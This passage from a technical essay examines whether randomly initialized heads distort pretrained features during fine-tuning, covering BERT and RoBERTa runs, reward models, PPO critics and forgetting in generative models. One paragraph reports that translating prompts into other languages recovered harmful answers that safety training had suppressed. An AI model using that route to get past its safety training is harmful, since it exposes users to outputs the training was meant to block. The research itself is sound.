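That guarantee is vacuous at rank 8, which the experiments used. Because $\epsilon^2 - \epsilon^3$ is at most 4/27, the stated probability is negative for ranks below 38. The measured kernels do support the idea, since they had similar shapes for LoRA and full fine-tuning. And LoRA with a random head sometimes failed completely. On SST-2 it got 50.9% with no variation between seeds, as a model that always gives the same answer would, while LoRA after probing got 94.2%.

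Tomihari and Sato acknowledge that their analysis is limited because it treats fine-tuning as a single gradient step, under an approximation that holds only while the weights stay close to where they started. If a random head does damage, it does so in that first step. With a random head, about 20% of the change in outputs at the start of training on CB came through the features, compared with almost all of it after probing. But ten passes through the data can move RoBERTa's weights far from where they started, and the formulas don't describe what happens there.

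### Different heads, different shortcuts

If the random head matters, fine-tuning the same model with different random heads should sometimes produce different behaviour on unfamiliar data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found such differences when they fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, although the order of the training examples also varied between runs. Accuracy on familiar data was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tested the models on HANS, a test set built to catch models that assume one sentence follows from another whenever the two share their words. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

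In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied what separates such runs. They averaged the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models in different proportions and checked whether the loss on familiar data rose along the way. Earlier work had found no such rise for image classifiers fine-tuned from the same starting point. The BERT models, however, fell into two groups: the loss stayed low between members of the same group but rose between members of different groups. The groups were almost equally accurate on MNLI (84.4% and 83.9%), but on the word-overlap part of HANS the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller, with 12 models, averaged 9.6%.

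The runs differed only in their random head and the order of the training examples. Juneja and colleagues also tried LP-FT, which removed most of the grouping. Training a linear head on frozen features has essentially one best solution, so every run starts fine-tuning from the same head. They suggest that avoiding some of these basins may be part of LP-FT's advantage, but accuracy on HANS shifted only slightly. The head also isn't the only source of variation. On CoLA, where apparently only the order of the examples varied, one model out of 48 still ended up apart from the rest.

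They found no clear groups among RoBERTa models, which also did much better on HANS. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer, so better pretraining may make the random head less important. That would count against the 2022 account, which predicts that distortion does more harm as features improve.

### Reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. It usually starts with a reward model, which learns to score answers from pairs in which a person preferred one to the other. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, the most common design adds a small linear head to a language model and reads the score from the last token. If $w$ is the head's weights, and $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, the usual loss is

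$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(w^\top h_c - w^\top h_r\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The gradient of this loss pushes $h_c$ along $w$ and $h_r$ in the opposite direction. If the head is random, full fine-tuning therefore starts by pushing the features of good answers in an arbitrary direction. The 2022 argument applies more directly here than anywhere else in the training of chat models. Because only the direction $w$ affects the score, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, uses $w$ to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to the reward.

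Reward models tend to lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) compared a reward model with a scalar head to one that writes out its judgement. The scalar model fitted the training preferences much better but generalised poorly to other benchmarks. This matches the 2022 pattern, but the two models differ in their whole method of scoring, so the comparison can't show that the new head caused the poor generalisation.

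*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe on a layer some way below the last, in models that judge answers about images. The probe got better as the models grew, and always beat a probe on the last layer. On one benchmark, full fine-tuning matched this probe only in models with at least 8 billion weights, and on another it did worse than the probe at 32 billion. So frozen features as good as the distortion hypothesis requires may be common in large models, even though RoBERTa's weren't good enough. Starting a new head from the weights of a trained probe mattered only when there were too few training pairs to reach the best solution. That result seems to concern the head alone, so it isn't a test of LP-FT.

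Freezing the features doesn't guarantee a sensible reward either. One head in the same work learned to distinguish human from machine authors. On a benchmark where models wrote both answers, its scores disagreed with the correct labels.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) applied the test for damaged features to a judge model. It fitted new heads on the pretrained and fine-tuned features, using the same labelled examples for both, and compared the results. The aim was to check whether the fine-tuned model outperformed the untuned Qwen3.8-27B only because of its head. The scores are Brier scores, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

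| Benchmark | Fine-tuned model's own head, rescaled | New head on fine-tuned features | New head on untuned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 0.179 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| JudgeBench | 0.328 | 0.322 | 0.366 |
| RM-Bench | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.186 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.191 |

Fine-tuning improved the features on three benchmarks and left them about equal on the fourth, RewardBench 2. The model's own head, after a two-parameter adjustment, was nearly as good as a new one on the first three. Only RewardBench 2 looks like a case of a head making poor use of intact features, and the loss of accuracy there was small. The experiments did not compare a random head with a probed one.

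Features can also change a lot when the head isn't new. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned finished reward models further on narrow data, such as harmful medical or financial advice, with politeness data as a harmless control. In one Qwen model, the angle between the features of the two classes of answer was 31.3 degrees before this training, 11.8 degrees after the harmful data and 8.0 degrees after the politeness data. The spread of rewards also shrank, by a factor of 2 to 6. A random head can't have caused these changes, because the models started with a trained one. Yet overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than 5.5 points, so feature movement is again a poor guide to how much a model has lost.

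### Value models

The value model is the other model in reinforcement learning that gets a new head. PPO, a common algorithm, trains one network, the actor, to produce answers and uses another, the critic or value model, to predict how much reward to expect. Training then reinforces the actor's answers that did better than predicted. The critic usually starts as a copy of a language model with a new head that outputs a single number, and its early predictions can be very inaccurate.

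*T1* (2026), a system for training models to work in a computer terminal, measured this with explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. A critic without prior training started at −33.6, meaning the variance of its errors was about 35 times that of the rewards, and its score was below zero for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. After a warm-up of one pass through a training set, the critic's score never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

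Training the critic first resembles LP-FT, and at least one paper explains the benefit in the same terms. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), the actor and critic share all the layers below their heads. According to the paper, early gradients from the randomly initialized critic corrupt these layers, and the actor then has to unlearn the damage. Without a warm-up, the system scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents. But the warm-up also trains the shared layers, though ten times more slowly than the head. It also improves the critic's predictions, which would help the actor even if no features had changed.

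*EVPO* (2026) offers evidence for that simpler explanation. In two puzzle games, its researchers used the average reward in place of the critic's outputs for the first 25 or 50 steps. The critic still trained from the first step, so this did not protect any features from its gradients. The actor still did better than under ordinary PPO, and training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand also helped. The researchers attribute both gains to removing the noise that a bad critic adds to the actor's updates.

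For a critic with its own layers, the usual problem may be that its features change too little. With $v = w^\top h$ as the predicted value and $e$ as the error, the gradient of the squared-error loss $\tfrac12 e^2$ is $e\,h$ for the head and $e\,w$ for the features. New heads start with small weights, so the features get a small gradient while the head gets a large one. *S3AC* (2026) points out that gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole update when it exceeds a limit, makes this worse. If the head's gradient has length 50 and the lower layers' gradient has length 0.5, a limit of 1 shrinks both about fiftyfold, leaving the lower layers with 0.01. The paper raises the limit from 1 to 10 to address this. The equation is the same as Tomihari and Sato's, but here a small random head leaves the features with too little training when the critic needs them to adapt.

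*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) also found that critics need more than a fitted head. During critic pretraining, the loss dropped quickly as the predictions moved into the right range, then slowly as the critic learned which tokens were promising. The slow stage substantially affected final performance.

### Models that write text

A model that keeps its output layer can also lose abilities through fine-tuning, but the 2022 theorem does not explain that loss.

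Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) proposed one in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. Raghunathan is also an author of the 2022 distortion paper. Their idea is that a language model first works out, implicitly, which task a prompt is asking for, and that fine-tuning biases this guess toward the tasks in the fine-tuning data. In symbols,

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})\;p(\text{answer}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt}),$$

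and fine-tuning mostly changes the first factor. The ability itself remains, but the model applies it less often. They tested this by rewriting prompts so that they looked less like the fine-tuning data while still needing the same ability. Because most fine-tuning data are in English, translating a prompt into another language often worked. It recovered some of the skills that instruction tuning had suppressed, and also some of the harmful answers that safety training had suppressed.

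This resembles the finding of Mai and colleagues that fine-tuned image classifiers could still tell the missing categories apart but gave all of them lower scores. In both cases the model appears to have forgotten something it has only stopped using, and neither explanation requires a randomly initialized head.

Generative fine-tuning also depends on the quality of the pretrained features, as one would expect from the 2022 account. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught language models invented facts that depended on something the models already knew. For example, they assigned each continent an animal, trained the model on sentences linking Italy or Paris to the crab, and then asked which animal belonged to Munich. The model never saw the rule itself. They tested 70 relations on 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights, training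 all the weights until each model had learned every training example.

Before fine-tuning, they also measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original fact (the continent) from the pretrained features. Across relations, the probe's accuracy correlated strongly with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new cases (0.87 to 0.92 within each model). The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the fact, how common the subjects were, and the number of subjects and answers. How linearly readable a fact was mattered more than how well the model could state it. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong animal, the corresponding continent was more often among the probe's top answers than among the pretrained model's own.

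So these models generalised much as a linear probe on their original features would, even though every weight was free to change. That counts against severe distortion, at least for new subjects of the same kind, which are only mildly unfamiliar. The experiment also nearly recreates the random-head condition, because the output weights for "crab" have nothing to do with Europe, which makes the pretrained output layer about as arbitrary for this task as a new one. Mehri and Schütze didn't measure feature movement or train the output layer first, so it's unclear whether the arbitrary labels caused any harm.

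### What follows for alignment training

The account can be tested wherever alignment training uses a new head. If a probe on a frozen language model scores held-out preference pairs nearly as well as a fully fine-tuned reward model, then training the reward head before fine-tuning the whole model should produce better scores on unfamiliar prompts than fine-tuning from a random head. The same prediction applies to a safety classifier with a new head that has to recognise kinds of abuse absent from its training data. For critics, the prediction is about their own accuracy on unfamiliar situations, since a separate critic can affect the actor only through its predictions.

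Feature distortion is at most an analogy for what fine-tuning does to the chat model itself. If a model becomes less careful in unfamiliar situations after fine-tuning on instructions or preferences, neither the 2022 theorem nor the success of LP-FT on images is evidence about the cause.

No published experiment appears to have tested the prediction directly by training the same reward model or safety classifier from a random head and from a probed one, then comparing them on unfamiliar prompts. The closest work is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's imperfect labels. It tried both full fine-tuning and training new linear heads on frozen models. Fine-tuning gave better results and the overall trends were similar, but the paper didn't test training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model.
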